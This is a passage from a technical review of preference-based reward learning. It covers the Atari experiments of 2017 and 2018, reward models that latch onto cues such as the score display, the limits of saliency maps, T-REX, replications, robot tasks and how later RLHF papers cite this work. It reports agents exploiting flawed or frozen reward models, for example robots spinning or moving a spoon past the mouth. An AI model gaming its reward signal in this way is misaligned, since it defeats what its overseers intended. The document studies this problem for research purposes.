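The 2018 reward models offer some evidence against the idea that such models learned only to recognise episode endings. Ibarz and colleagues compared each model's loss with the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because no model can predict ties better than chance. In Beam Rider and Breakout, the loss stayed fairly close to that minimum. Few pairs of clips include an ending, and a model that recognised only deaths would have got many of the other comparisons wrong, so the models for these games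 must also have learned what earns points.

Space Invaders remains the most doubtful case. A survival reward nearly matches DQN there, and a memorised sequence of moves does even better. It would help to repeat the 2017 runs as a control with the raters' answers shuffled, so that the comparisons contain no information, and see how many points the agents still earn. At the $25 per run that Christiano and colleagues estimated, three runs on each of the seven games would cost about $525.

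## Looking inside reward models for the score display

A control with shuffled answers would measure how many points an agent earns without help from the raters. Researchers have to examine the reward model itself to find out what it has learned from genuine answers, starting with whether it relies on the score display.

### Noticing that the digits changed

A reward model can detect a change in the score by comparing the newest of its four frames with the one before. Let $D$ be the patch of screen that holds the score, and let $I_t(p)$ be the brightness of pixel $p$ in frame $t$. Then

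$$d_t = \sum_{p \in D} |I_t(p) - I_{t-1}(p)|$$

is zero while the score stays the same and positive when it changes. A neural network can easily compute something like this. A filter in its first layer that adds the newest frame and subtracts the previous one responds only where something has moved. It also responds to a moving ball, but later layers can give weight to some parts of the screen and none to others. The reward model that Ibarz and colleagues used had four layers of filters, followed by a layer that combines every location on the screen.

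Such a model can compare two clips just by counting the score changes in each. The 2017 team reduced every reward to its sign, so in a game without negative rewards this count would equal the clip's total reward. The model would then get nearly every synthetic label right.

### Reward models for Breakout and Seaquest

Michaud and colleagues looked for this shortcut in two games. They recorded a skilled agent's play and trained each reward model on the true reward instead of on human comparisons. The model had to predict this reward at every step, which was 1 if the agent scored and 0 otherwise. They expected this to produce more faithful reward models because it is an easier problem than learning from comparisons.

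To see what the networks relied on, they blurred one small region of the screen at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. They took this technique from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, which scores each location by half the squared change in the network's output. For a reward model $\hat r$, that is

$$S_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\hat r(I) - \hat r(I^{(i,j)})\right)^2,$$

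where $I^{(i,j)}$ is the image $I$ with a blur around location $(i,j)$. Plotting $S_{ij}$ over the whole screen gives a heat map, usually called a *saliency map*.

In Breakout, the ball's position usually mattered most, while in Seaquest the score display did. Michaud and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. Seaquest updates its display in the same step as the reward, but Breakout updates it one step later, too late for a network that must predict each step's reward separately.

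A one-step delay would matter much less in preference-based learning, where only the total over a clip counts. In a 25-step clip, the display would miss a point only if the agent scored it on the last step, which is one point in 25. A Breakout reward model fitted to comparisons could therefore learn to use the score, so the reassuring heat map doesn't justify leaving the score visible.

Michaud and colleagues then removed the score and gave the altered screens to the same reward models. The Breakout model's predictions stayed correct, but the Seaquest model's became much noisier. Finally, they trained agents for 10 million steps on the true reward and on the learned rewards, with and without the score on the screen.

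| Game and source of reward | Score visible | Score removed | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, true reward | 360 | 259 | 72% |
| Breakout, reward model | 142 | 90 | 63% |
| Seaquest, true reward | 1,746 | 934 | 53% |
| Seaquest, reward model | 712 | 540 | 76% |

Agents trained on the Seaquest reward model kept three quarters of their score even though the model had lost its main source of information. Their gain over random play, which scores 108 points, fell by 28%, much less than it would have if the model had depended on that source. The model must have retained some information about shooting or collecting divers, because a reward for survival alone earns almost nothing in Seaquest.

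The agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, which is strange because removing it did not change their reward. The differences may be partly chance, since the paper's table gives one number per setting and no measure of spread. The agents may also have used the score for something other than predicting reward.

### What a heat map can prove

A heat map can show that a network is sensitive to part of the screen. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* tested this on agents that had an obvious shortcut. The researchers added pixels at the top of the screen that encoded a strong player's most likely next move, and trained agents to copy that player. Control agents saw random pixels in the same place. Both groups reached human-level scores and looked alike in play, but their heat maps clearly differed. When 31 students watched one agent of each kind play Breakout,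 48% thought the agent with the hints had the more robust strategy. After they saw the heat maps, 26% did.

It is much harder to tell from a heat map what a network does with the information. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied an agent that had learned Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, from the true reward. In its heat maps, the score display was often as important as the character it controlled. They froze the display, made it count down, reset it to zero every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. Each change made the agent play worse by a different amount, usually because it died early, but the heat maps hardly changed, so they gave almost no indication of which alterations would harm the agent.

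One explanation that Atrey and colleagues considered is that in a deterministic game, which always unfolds in the same way, the score shows how far the agent has got along a familiar route, so the agent can use it to look up the next move. This might also explain why Michaud and colleagues' true-reward agents did worse without the display. If so, covering the score in 2017 and 2018 had the further benefit of making memorised routes harder to follow. But the altered digits may simply have disrupted the network because the score had never behaved that way in training.

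Atrey and colleagues also collected 46 claims about agents that earlier papers had based on saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three. The claim that a Pong agent exploits determinism deserves the same caution, because it too is based on a heat map, which showed the agent's network barely responding to the approaching ball.

Michaud and colleagues recommend using heat maps to form hypotheses and then testing them with specially made images. They did this in a small grid world where an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square in one of two corners. The agent covers the goal when it arrives, and the heat maps suggested that the reward model's predictions depended only on whether a goal was visible after each move, not on the agent's position before it. The researchers confirmed this by deleting the goal, which led the model to predict a reward of about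 1 although the agent had not reached a goal.

This model's predictions were badly wrong when there were goals in both corners, because one goal always stayed visible. Yet agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The model gave slightly negative rewards for ordinary steps and about zero for reaching a goal, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Multiplying every reward by ten would also change all the predictions without changing the best behaviour, while swapping the rewards of the two best outcomes might change that behaviour completely. A heat map doesn't distinguish output changes that affect behaviour from those that don't, so it can show that a reward model uses a cue, but not whether an agent's score depends on it.

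### Cues that stayed visible in the early papers

The reward models in both early papers could not have used the score, because it was covered on the screen. The 2018 paper's results with synthetic labels are consistent with this. In Seaquest, the reward model's loss was between 50% and 100% above the lowest possible value. A model with access to the score should have come closer to that minimum, since the labels were based on the score.

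The same reasoning applies to the speedometer in Enduro, which may have stayed visible in 2018. Two similar clips may differ by only one point, and a model that used the speedometer could often have identified the better one. The reward model's loss was more than four times the minimum. According to Ibarz and colleagues, it failed to distinguish many similar clips and learned to recognise important events such as crashes. So the speedometer probably contributed little, even if it was visible.

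Other cues remained on the screen, and not all of them are leaks. A submarine's explosion is part of what the raters were judging, so a reward model should give it a low reward. The model does not have to know what caused the explosion. The agent has to learn how to avoid one, as it would if it were trained on the true reward. A counter of remaining lives is different, because it exists only to inform the player. Most real tasks have no such counter, so a reward model that relies on it has learned nothing it could use elsewhere.

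The lives counter could have revealed deaths but not points. It can't have mattered much for synthetic labels, which penalised only the end of a game. It could have mattered more for human labels, because the raters penalised every death, but a death is usually visible in the game itself.

The screens that follow a death are a less clear case. Raters were supposed to treat them as average play, so a reward model that penalised them would not have matched what the raters wanted. The error would probably have done little harm, since the agent sees those screens only after dying.

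Changes in level and scenery could cause more trouble. Suppose skilled agents score quickly in Breakout when few bricks are left, and the reward model learns to reward screens with few bricks. An agent could then earn high reward from the model by leaving the last few bricks intact. Changes in the background did confuse the 2017 agent that drove alongside other cars.

### When the mask became a cue

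Masking the score display can also add a cue, as it did in 2018, when slightly misaligned black patches cut some of the agent's scores to zero. The position of the patch revealed whether a frame came from the expert's recordings or from the agent's own play. The agent learned to imitate the expert with the patch in one position and apparently could not apply what it had learned when it played with the patch in another.

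Ibarz and colleagues tried to make the agent less sensitive by adding noise and restricting how closely it could fit its data, but every attempt made performance significantly worse.

A mismatch like this could also mislead a reward model if the experiment used automatic labels, which always rate the expert's clip above the agent's. With the full number of comparisons, the reward model first trained on 500 ordinary labels and 1,000 automatic ones. It could have predicted all the automatic labels correctly from the position of the patch alone, and so learned to reward something the agent could never produce. The paper does not report whether this happened.

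### Accurate reward models that train bad agents

Removing one misleading cue still leaves all the others. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied what happens when a reward model relies on features that merely accompany good behaviour. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they recorded 324 attempts by an expert policy, with between none and all of its actions replaced by random ones. They compared every attempt with every other, using the true reward to decide which was better. This produced

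$$\binom{324}{2} = 52{,}326$$

comparisons, almost ten times as many as in a 2017 Atari run. They then trained agents on the finished reward models.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model gave its own agent a higher total reward than it gave the far better agent trained on the true reward, so the reinforcement learning algorithm was not at fault. In the recorded attempts at the feeding task, the robot nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward forward movement instead of closeness to the mouth. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, good attempts happened to involve slightly faster joint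 movement, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

Accuracy on new comparisons was a poor guide to a reward model's quality because those comparisons came from the same kinds of attempts as the training data. None of them showed a spoon behind the head or an arm spinning at full speed. In one test with noisy labels, Tien and colleagues found that reward models with 99.5% accuracy were further from the true goal than others with 98.5%. The close fit that Ibarz and colleagues report for some Atari reward models is therefore weak evidence that those models would stay accurate if the agent's behaviour changed.

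Removing irrelevant inputs, as the Atari teams did with the score, worked well in the reaching task, where performance improved almost in proportion to the number of inputs removed. Removing them did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the model needed but was using wrongly.

Hiding too much information from the reward model can also cause failure. In a separate feeding test, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model received all the relevant information, but only 4% when the model's input didn't show where the food was. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited input, so the missing information was essential for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

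*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric* (2025) takes a broader approach to masking in Atari games. An object detector finds the moving objects and hides the irrelevant background from the agent. The agents performed well, handled visual disturbances significantly better and depended less on a known shortcut in Pong. The same masking could be applied to a reward model's input. It would remove the score unless the detector classified the changing digits as objects.

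### Shortcuts that more comparisons can correct

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes six small grid-world tasks with misleading cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. In the recorded attempts, agents mostly walk to the goal and stop there, so still water usually means success. A reward model can learn to reward still water, and an agent can then collect that reward by standing still anywhere.

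Chen and colleagues limited poor attempts to 10% of the recordings, reasoning that real failures are expensive and therefore rare in real data. They gave the standard preference method 300 comparisons in the simpler tasks and 600 in the harder ones. A run's success depended mainly on whether its reward model had learned the wrong cue. In a task with lava to avoid, the average return was 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8 over five runs, because some runs went well and others failed completely.

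Their own method chooses the attempts predicted to be most informative and sorts them into a ranked list. Placing an attempt in the list shows how it compares with all the others there, so the same number of questions yields more information. The method raised the average return in the lava task to 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. In a larger test with 25 runs per method, 2 runs failed with their method and 6 with the standard one, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.08$).

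More data also helped the standard method, but slowly. Some runs still failed with 900 comparisons instead of the 150 that the new method started from. The results became about as consistent as the new method's only with 1,500 comparisons.

The Atari teams had a better remedy in 2017 and 2018 because they kept collecting comparisons while the agent learned. A rater would then soon mark down a spinning arm, an agent that stood still to calm the water, or a Breakout agent that avoided hitting the last bricks.

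However, continued labelling can't correct a reward model that relies on the score display. In Seaquest, the agent can change the display only by earning points, so the model's predictions stay right throughout training and raters never see a clip that contradicts them. The agent may also play very well. The shortcut would become apparent only in a task without a score, so experimenters have to cover the display before training starts.

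Not all later software hides the score. The *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes test environments for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate experts. It lists a score visible in the observation as one of the unintended sources of reward information that its adapted benchmarks should remove. But according to the package description, HumanCompatibleAI's *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, the Atari games have episodes of constant length, yet most still show the score. A researcher who uses these games as supplied avoids the problem with episode endings but has to cover the score separately.

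## Later Atari studies with other agents and protocols

All the 2017 Atari results came from one learning algorithm in one team's code. If other people get similar scores with a different algorithm or their own implementation, the original results are less likely to have been an accident of the set-up.

### The same method with DQN

Ibarz and colleagues made the earliest such change. Besides their runs with expert recordings, they trained agents on comparisons alone, as in 2017, but with an improved DQN in place of A2C. They list the scores for the six games that both teams used. The column headings give the number of comparisons.

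| Game | A2C, 3,300 | A2C, 5,500 | DQN, 3,400 | DQN, 6,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

DQN and A2C scored about the same in Pong and Seaquest. In Beam Rider, DQN scored 60% to 70% less than A2C. In Breakout, DQN scored two to five times as much as A2C, and in Enduro it learned to race, while A2C had scored nothing. In Q\*bert, DQN scored higher than A2C with the smaller number of comparisons but much lower with the larger number.

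These gaps are much bigger than any effect of sticky actions on DQN. When Machado and colleagues added sticky actions to DQN trained on the true reward, its Beam Rider score fell by 135 points, while replacing A2C with DQN lowered the Beam Rider score by at least 6,000. Given the uncertainty in their data, the true loss from sticky actions in Beam Rider could be up to 20%, but even that is a third of the smaller gap between the agents. The largest drop in their five games was 11%, in Asterix. So the biggest known source of variation in these scores is the choice of agent, together with other changes between the two papers, such as using one reward model instead of several.

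A score therefore means little until we know how the same agent does on the true reward. A2C scored zero in Enduro when learning from preferences, but it also had trouble with the game's true reward, so the zero may not reflect a failure of preference learning. Ibarz and colleagues report that Breakout scores depended greatly on whether the agent discovered "tunneling behind the wall", which means opening a gap in the bricks and bouncing the ball around behind them. Some of the difference between 20 and 100 points may come from whether a run happened to find that tactic.

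Extra comparisons did not reliably help DQN either. Its score in Beam Rider peaked with few comparisons and declined with more. This could be chance, since each setting had three runs, but it is a little worrying because a survival reward alone earns a good score in that game.

Ibarz and colleagues conclude that reward learning works with two very different algorithms "with comparable success". This conclusion is fair for Pong and Seaquest. They also tried agents that predict the whole distribution of future reward instead of its average, but could not get training to stabilise. Both teams' agents played deterministic games, so their agreement is not evidence about whether reward learning depends on determinism.

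### Ranking twelve recordings

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, changed the protocol as well as the agent. Their method, T-REX, needs no rater during training. It works in three steps:

1. Take 12 recorded games of varying quality and rank them from worst to best. The recordings came from an agent at different stages of learning, and in the main experiment the true score determined the ranking.
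2. Cut pairs of clips out of the recordings, usually 6,000 pairs of 50 to 100 observations each. Label the clip from the higher-ranked game as better, and fit a reward model with the same Bradley-Terry loss as in 2017.
3. Freeze the reward model and train a new agent on it for 50 million frames.

The agents learned with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a successor to A2C that limits how far each update can change the policy.

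The team masked more of the screen than either early paper did. They hid the score and the number of lives from the reward model, in case it learned something crude, such as counting the digits in the score. They also hid Beam Rider's sector number and enemy count, Seaquest's oxygen meter and diver count, and the lower half of Enduro's dashboard. Some of Enduro's dashboard stayed visible, and heat maps of the finished reward model show some attention on the odometer, which measures how far the car has driven.

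The table compares T-REX with the best of its 12 recordings. It also shows the results when crowd workers ranked the recordings, and the scores Brown and colleagues later got from a survival reward alone while testing D-REX.

| Game | Best recording | T-REX | Crowd accuracy | T-REX, crowd rankings | Survival reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 | 5,584 |
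| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 | Not listed |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 | 624 |

With correct rankings, T-REX beat the best recording in seven of the eight games. Each T-REX score is the best of three runs, which somewhat overstates its typical performance. The team also tried T-REX with recordings of novice human players in five games. It beat the best recording in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Ms. Pac-Man or in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored zero.

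Brown and colleagues point out that ranking 12 recordings takes at most 66 comparisons, against 3,400 for the agents of Ibarz and colleagues. The contrast is less dramatic than it sounds, since each of the 66 comparisons covers two whole games instead of two 1.7-second clips. (The 2018 scores they quote also came from runs with 6,800 comparisons, which makes the contrast in numbers larger.)

Two of the weak results, in Pong and Hero, repeat earlier failures. T-REX's reward model for Pong gave higher rewards to long games without a decisive winner. Similarly, when Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training in 2017, their Pong agents played endless volleys. Hero is one of the three games in which frozen reward models collapsed in 2018. When raters kept labelling during training, Pong agents scored 19 or 20 with both A2C and DQN, so fresh comparisons seem to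 matter more in Pong than the choice of algorithm.

### Later clips and positive rewards

Two details of T-REX could bring back the quirks that the masking was meant to remove.

In every game except Enduro, Brown and colleagues paired clips so that the one from the better recording started at least as late in its game as the one from the worse recording. They found that this worked better than choosing clips at random, and suggested that it encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses.

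The rule also makes the labels easy to predict for the wrong reason. Suppose that both recordings last $T$ steps, the worse clip starts at a random time $t_i$, and the better clip starts at a random time between $t_i$ and $T$. The average starting times are then

$$E[t_i] = \frac{T}{2}, \qquad E[t_j] = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{T}{2} + T\right) = \frac{3T}{4}.$$

The better clip starts a quarter of a game later than the worse one on average, and never earlier. A reward model could label nearly every training pair correctly just by detecting how far the game has advanced.

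Some of the reward models seem to have taken this shortcut. The Breakout model put most of its weight on the remaining bricks, giving its highest reward to a screen with many bricks gone and its lowest to a full wall. The Space Invaders model gave its lowest reward to the opening screen. The shortcut is fairly harmless in these two games because the player can only clear the screen by scoring. In a game that advances even when the player doesn't score, it would reward an agent for surviving longer.

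The other detail is the sigmoid function, which T-REX applies to the predicted reward, as D-REX later did:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

A prediction of −2 becomes 0.12, a prediction of 0 becomes 0.5, and a prediction of 2 becomes 0.88. A single excellent step can therefore give at most 0.5 more reward than a neutral one. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless run of neutral steps has a discounted return of 50, a hundred times that maximum bonus. If PPO receives the episode endings, the agent loses far more reward by dying than it can gain from any one good shot.

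PPO almost certainly received the endings. Brown and colleagues used the standard implementation from OpenAI's Baselines library with its default settings, and mention no attempt to hide the endings. *T-REX-IRL*, an independent reimplementation, changed only two of the library's files, one to choose between the true and learned rewards and the other to compute the learned reward. The survival-only agents from the D-REX experiments are stronger evidence, since they came from the same group and must have received the endings.

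The last column of the table shows how much of T-REX's score a survival reward could explain. In Beam Rider, the survival reward did better than T-REX, so T-REX's score there is no evidence that the rankings taught the agent anything. The survival reward accounts for 60% of T-REX's score in Space Invaders, about half in Q\*bert and a third in Breakout, but none of it in Enduro or Seaquest.

The crowd rankings support the same conclusion. Brown and colleagues collected six answers for each pair of recordings and kept the pairs with a clear majority. They report accuracies between 63% and 88%, but their table lists 58.6% for Enduro. The crowd ranked 34 of 54 pairs correctly in Beam Rider and 34 of 58 in Enduro, compared with 27 and 29 expected from guessing. Both sets of rankings were poor, yet the Beam Rider agent did as well as it did with perfect rankings, while the Enduro agent scored almost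 nothing. This is probably because survival makes up for bad rankings in Beam Rider but does not help in Enduro.

T-REX's success in Enduro with correct rankings is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn a game from comparisons, although the reward model may have learned partly from the odometer. For Enduro, the team compared whole games instead of short clips, and the odometer was still visible. Its reading would be higher for a better driver, who covers more distance. The heat maps also show attention on the agent's car and the car it is passing, but they don't measure how much the reward model's score depended on the cars or the odometer.

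### A repeatable trick in Q\*bert

T-REX scored 32,346 in Q\*bert, 40 times the score of the best recording, although its reward model predicted the true score poorly. Brown and colleagues watched the agent to find out why and saw that it had learned a repeatable way to make Coily, the snake that chases the player, jump off the edge of the pyramid, which earns points. None of the recordings showed this trick.

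The reward model cannot have learned from the recordings that the trick is valuable. More plausibly, getting rid of a pursuer keeps the agent alive, and the points were a by-product. The crowd rankings support this explanation, since they were only 76% accurate and yet the agent trained on them scored twice as much. A high score in this game is therefore a poor measure of how well a reward model has captured the game's aim.

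It is less clear whether the trick depended on determinism. Machado and colleagues mention that agents can exploit bugs in Q\*bert with a perfectly timed sequence of actions, and that random starting positions do not prevent this. But luring Coily off the pyramid is also an ordinary tactic that a player can use by watching the screen. Running the trained agent with sticky actions would show whether it relied on a timed sequence or responded to the screen, but Brown and colleagues report no such test.

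### People who rebuilt the systems

Matthew Rahtz reproduced two of the 2017 Atari results, as he describes in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. His agents learned to play Pong from synthetic labels in 20 million timesteps, and learned to drive alongside other cars in Enduro from human labels.

The Enduro result is the more valuable one because, of the 2017 results, driving level with other cars was the hardest to explain by a quirk of the game. A rater spent about an hour on 500 comparisons of random play, then another hour making comparisons while the agent trained. Rahtz made the task easier by putting a time limit on the game so that the weather never changed, since changes in the background had confused the 2017 agent.

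He also simplified the original system by using one reward model instead of several, picking clips at random, asking for comparisons at a constant rate and making no allowance for answers given at random. The two results evidently don't depend on the parts he left out. But he kept the deterministic version of the games, and his documentation doesn't mention covering the score or hiding the endings.

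Rahtz raises a doubt missing from the early papers. By the end of an Enduro run, the rater has compared clips covering nearly every position the car can have on the road, so the reward model may have memorised the answers instead of learning a general rule about what the rater wants. He suggests testing this with a much simpler model. It would rank the clips the rater has already judged and give each new clip a reward based on the most similar ranked clip. If that worked as well, these games would be too simple to show whether a neural network can generalise from comparisons. This concern would remain even if the emulator were random and the whole dashboard were covered.

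In Pong, he noticed that the reward model seemed to give a small reward whenever the agent hit the ball, although the synthetic labels reflected only points. A hit often comes shortly before a point, so the model had apparently learned that hits were useful without a human rater suggesting it. He observed this informally, by watching a graph, but it fits the idea that the model learned something about the game from the labels.

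*T-REX-IRL* also reports scores far above those of its recordings. It used clips of a fixed length and trained on 16 pairs at a time, so the results don't depend on those details of T-REX. But it kept the deterministic games and changed PPO only to accept a learned reward, so it would also have reproduced any benefit from the endings.

The imitation library offers working code for preference learning on Atari, but its tutorial is too small to count as a replication. The tutorial collects 15 comparisons in Asteroids and cuts episodes off after 100 steps. The final reward model gets 7 of the 15 comparisons right, about what guessing would achieve.

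### Adversarial methods on the same games

If Atari made any learned reward look good, methods that learn a reward in other ways should succeed there too. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, tested adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which uses expert play instead of comparisons. A network learns to distinguish the agent's play from the expert's, and the agent earns reward for play that the network classifies as the expert's.

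Tucker and colleagues found that the basic version never beat random play in any Atari game they tried. To stabilise it, they trained the network on more of the agent's past play, kept the average and spread of the reward constant, and compressed each screen into a short description. The improved agent came close to expert play in Catcher, a simple game of catching falling blocks. In Enduro it learned to accelerate and stay on the road but kept hitting other cars, and scored far below the expert's 400-odd points.

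They blame unstable training and overfitting. A stack of four Atari frames contains 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for a simulated humanoid robot, and the network had only eight expert games to learn from. It can therefore learn to distinguish the expert's screens from the agent's by details that have nothing to do with skill. A network that compares two clips of the agent's own play has fewer such details to rely on.

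Brown and colleagues got similar results with GAIL, a related method. They gave it ten recordings from the best player available to T-REX and told it which actions that player had taken. In five of the eight games it still scored less than one point, and in Pong it lost every point. It scored 0.28 in Breakout, where an agent rewarded only for surviving scores 69.

So a learned reward does not automatically benefit from Atari's quirks, and in these games rankings and comparisons provided information that the adversarial methods did not capture. But adversarial training is hard to stabilise in any setting with complex images, so its failure here may be due more to the method than to Atari. Also, survival earns no points in Enduro, the game that Tucker and colleagues studied most closely.

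### Randomness, endings and masking since 2018

The later studies differ in which quirks they removed.

| Study | Agent | Sticky actions | Episode endings | Score display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues, comparisons only | DQN | No | Hidden | Covered |
| Rahtz | A2C | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Brown and colleagues, T-REX | PPO | Not stated | Almost certainly available | Covered for the reward model |
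| *T-REX-IRL* | PPO | No | Available | Not stated |
| imitation tutorial | PPO | No | Hidden | Visible |
| Tucker and colleagues | PPO | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of them reports using sticky actions, so independent replication has done little to settle the question of determinism.

A brief search found no new studies of preference learning on Atari from 2025 or 2026, though it could easily have missed some. Researchers still use the 2017 procedure, but on other tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) follows it to fit three models to 100,000 comparisons of simulated robots. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses an AI model that interprets images, instead of a human rater, to judge a simulated robot arm.

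## Evidence outside Atari, and what later RLHF papers cited

Christiano and colleagues also tried their method on simulated robots, which have no score display, and changed those tasks so that they didn't end early. Later researchers applied the method to language models, where most of the Atari quirks are absent or harmless. If the method works in both settings, much of the case for it does not depend on Atari.

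### Eight simulated robots

The robot tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In five of them, a robot has to move: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a swimmer, a running cheetah and a four-legged ant. In the other three, an arm reaches for a target or a cart balances one or two pendulums. In separate runs, the team trained each robot on 700 human comparisons, on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels, and on the true reward. Each comparison used two 1.5-second clips, so 700 comparisons covered at most 35 minutes of motion.

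In all eight tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than the true-reward agents. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped because it also credited behaviour that usually leads to high reward. In most tasks, human labels were 50% to 100% as effective as synthetic ones. They were much more effective in the ant task, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer an ant that was standing upright.

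These results are more consistent than the Atari ones, and each synthetic setting had five runs instead of three. Human labels still had only one run per task, and one of the paper's authors did the rating for the arm and the cheetah. The tasks were also easier for a reward model. Each true reward is a quadratic function of the measurements the model received, and "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" notes that a simpler method could have learned it. The experiments also left out the usual penalty for large torques, because raters can't see torque in a video. That was reasonable, but it removed a part of the reward that comparisons could not have taught.

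The robots' reward models received measurements such as positions and velocities, so their input included no score display. In the running tasks, however, the reward is mostly forward speed, which is close to something the robot measures directly. That measurement is comparable to Enduro's speedometer, except that experimenters can cover the speedometer, while the robot needs to measure its speed in order to run.

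A survival reward would not have helped either, because the team had replaced the early endings with a penalty for falling.

The simulator is as deterministic as an Atari emulator, but the learning algorithm varies the robot's movements at random. Small errors tend to grow when a robot is balancing, so a memorised sequence of movements would probably end in a fall.

The robot experiments also support one of the Atari findings. When the team collected all 700 synthetic labels at the start of training, the agents did poorly, as they had in Atari, so the need for fresh labels doesn't come from a quirk of the emulator. Unlike in Atari, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting each clip's total reward. Christiano and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the size of the rewards varied in the robot tasks.

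### The backflip

With 900 comparisons, the hopper robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. The team also used 800 comparisons to teach the cheetah robot to run forward on one leg.

The hopper's backflip is hard to explain by any quirk. The hopper's usual reward favours moving forward, and a reward for survival would favour standing still. Nothing in the simulator makes flipping worthwhile, so the goal must have come from the comparisons. This evidence has the same limits as that from the Enduro agent that drove level with other cars, because the authors did the rating themselves and present videos instead of a measured score.

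### Raters who make mistakes

Most of the robot evidence, like most of the Atari evidence, comes from synthetic labels without errors. The benchmark *B-Pref* (2021) measures what happens when the program answering the comparisons behaves more like a person. Some versions of the program sometimes give wrong answers, others give more weight to the end of a clip, and others skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything good. The benchmark's four robot tasks are walking on two legs, walking on four, pressing a button and sweeping an object into place. The agents receive readings from the robot's body instead of images.

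Its developers tested a new implementation of the 2017 method and a successor called PEBBLE, with ten runs per setting. Both did fairly well when the labels were correct but often did badly when some were wrong. Ibarz and colleagues had found that error rates of 5% to 10% did little harm in most Atari games. Raters' mistakes may have done unusually little harm in Atari, although the two experiments modeled errors differently. On the four-legged robot, programs that marked similar clips as ties or skipped some pairs taught the agent better than a program that always chose the better clip.

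### What later papers cite the Atari work for

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, relied heavily on the two Atari papers. They proposed learned rewards as a general way to make AI systems do what their users intend. Three of the six authors had worked on the 2017 paper. They cite the Atari work in support of four claims:

- Deep neural networks can learn a reward from comparisons, or from comparisons and recordings together.
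- An agent can learn from such a reward without exploiting its errors.
- Raters need to keep giving feedback while the agent trains.
- Agents exploit a reward model that stops learning.

The second claim is the least secure. Leike and colleagues list success in Atari among a few examples suggesting that agents need not exploit a learned reward in practice, but in the same part of the paper they reprint the 2018 graphs of agents exploiting frozen reward models. They acknowledge that the problem may be "the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

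They also reprint the 2018 plots of learned reward against true reward and describe the Hero reward model as well aligned. Yet Hero is one of the three games in which new agents exploited the frozen reward model. Evidently, a reward model that closely matched the true reward on the first agent's play was not always usable for training a new agent.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to language models at OpenAI. Half of its eight authors had worked on at least one of the Atari papers. It followed the 2017 paper in asking people to choose between samples. It described the earlier experiments as confined to "relatively simple simulated environments" and gave this as a reason to try language, but did not cite their results as proof that the method would work on text.

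*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) mentions the two Atari papers in a single sentence on related research. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to older work on ranking search results, and their training procedure to Ziegler and colleagues. When they discuss systems that exploit a learned reward, they cite an example from robotics.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) cites neither Atari paper and follows the procedure of Stiennon and colleagues. Eight months later, *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, cites the 2017 paper as the source for RLHF. Lambert's 2025 textbook treats the 2017 paper similarly. Citations like these credit the paper with the method and don't use its Atari scores as evidence.

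### Learning from comparisons of text

A language model writes by choosing one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In RLHF, the language model is the agent, a prompt is the start of an episode, and choosing a token is an action. The reward model scores the finished response.

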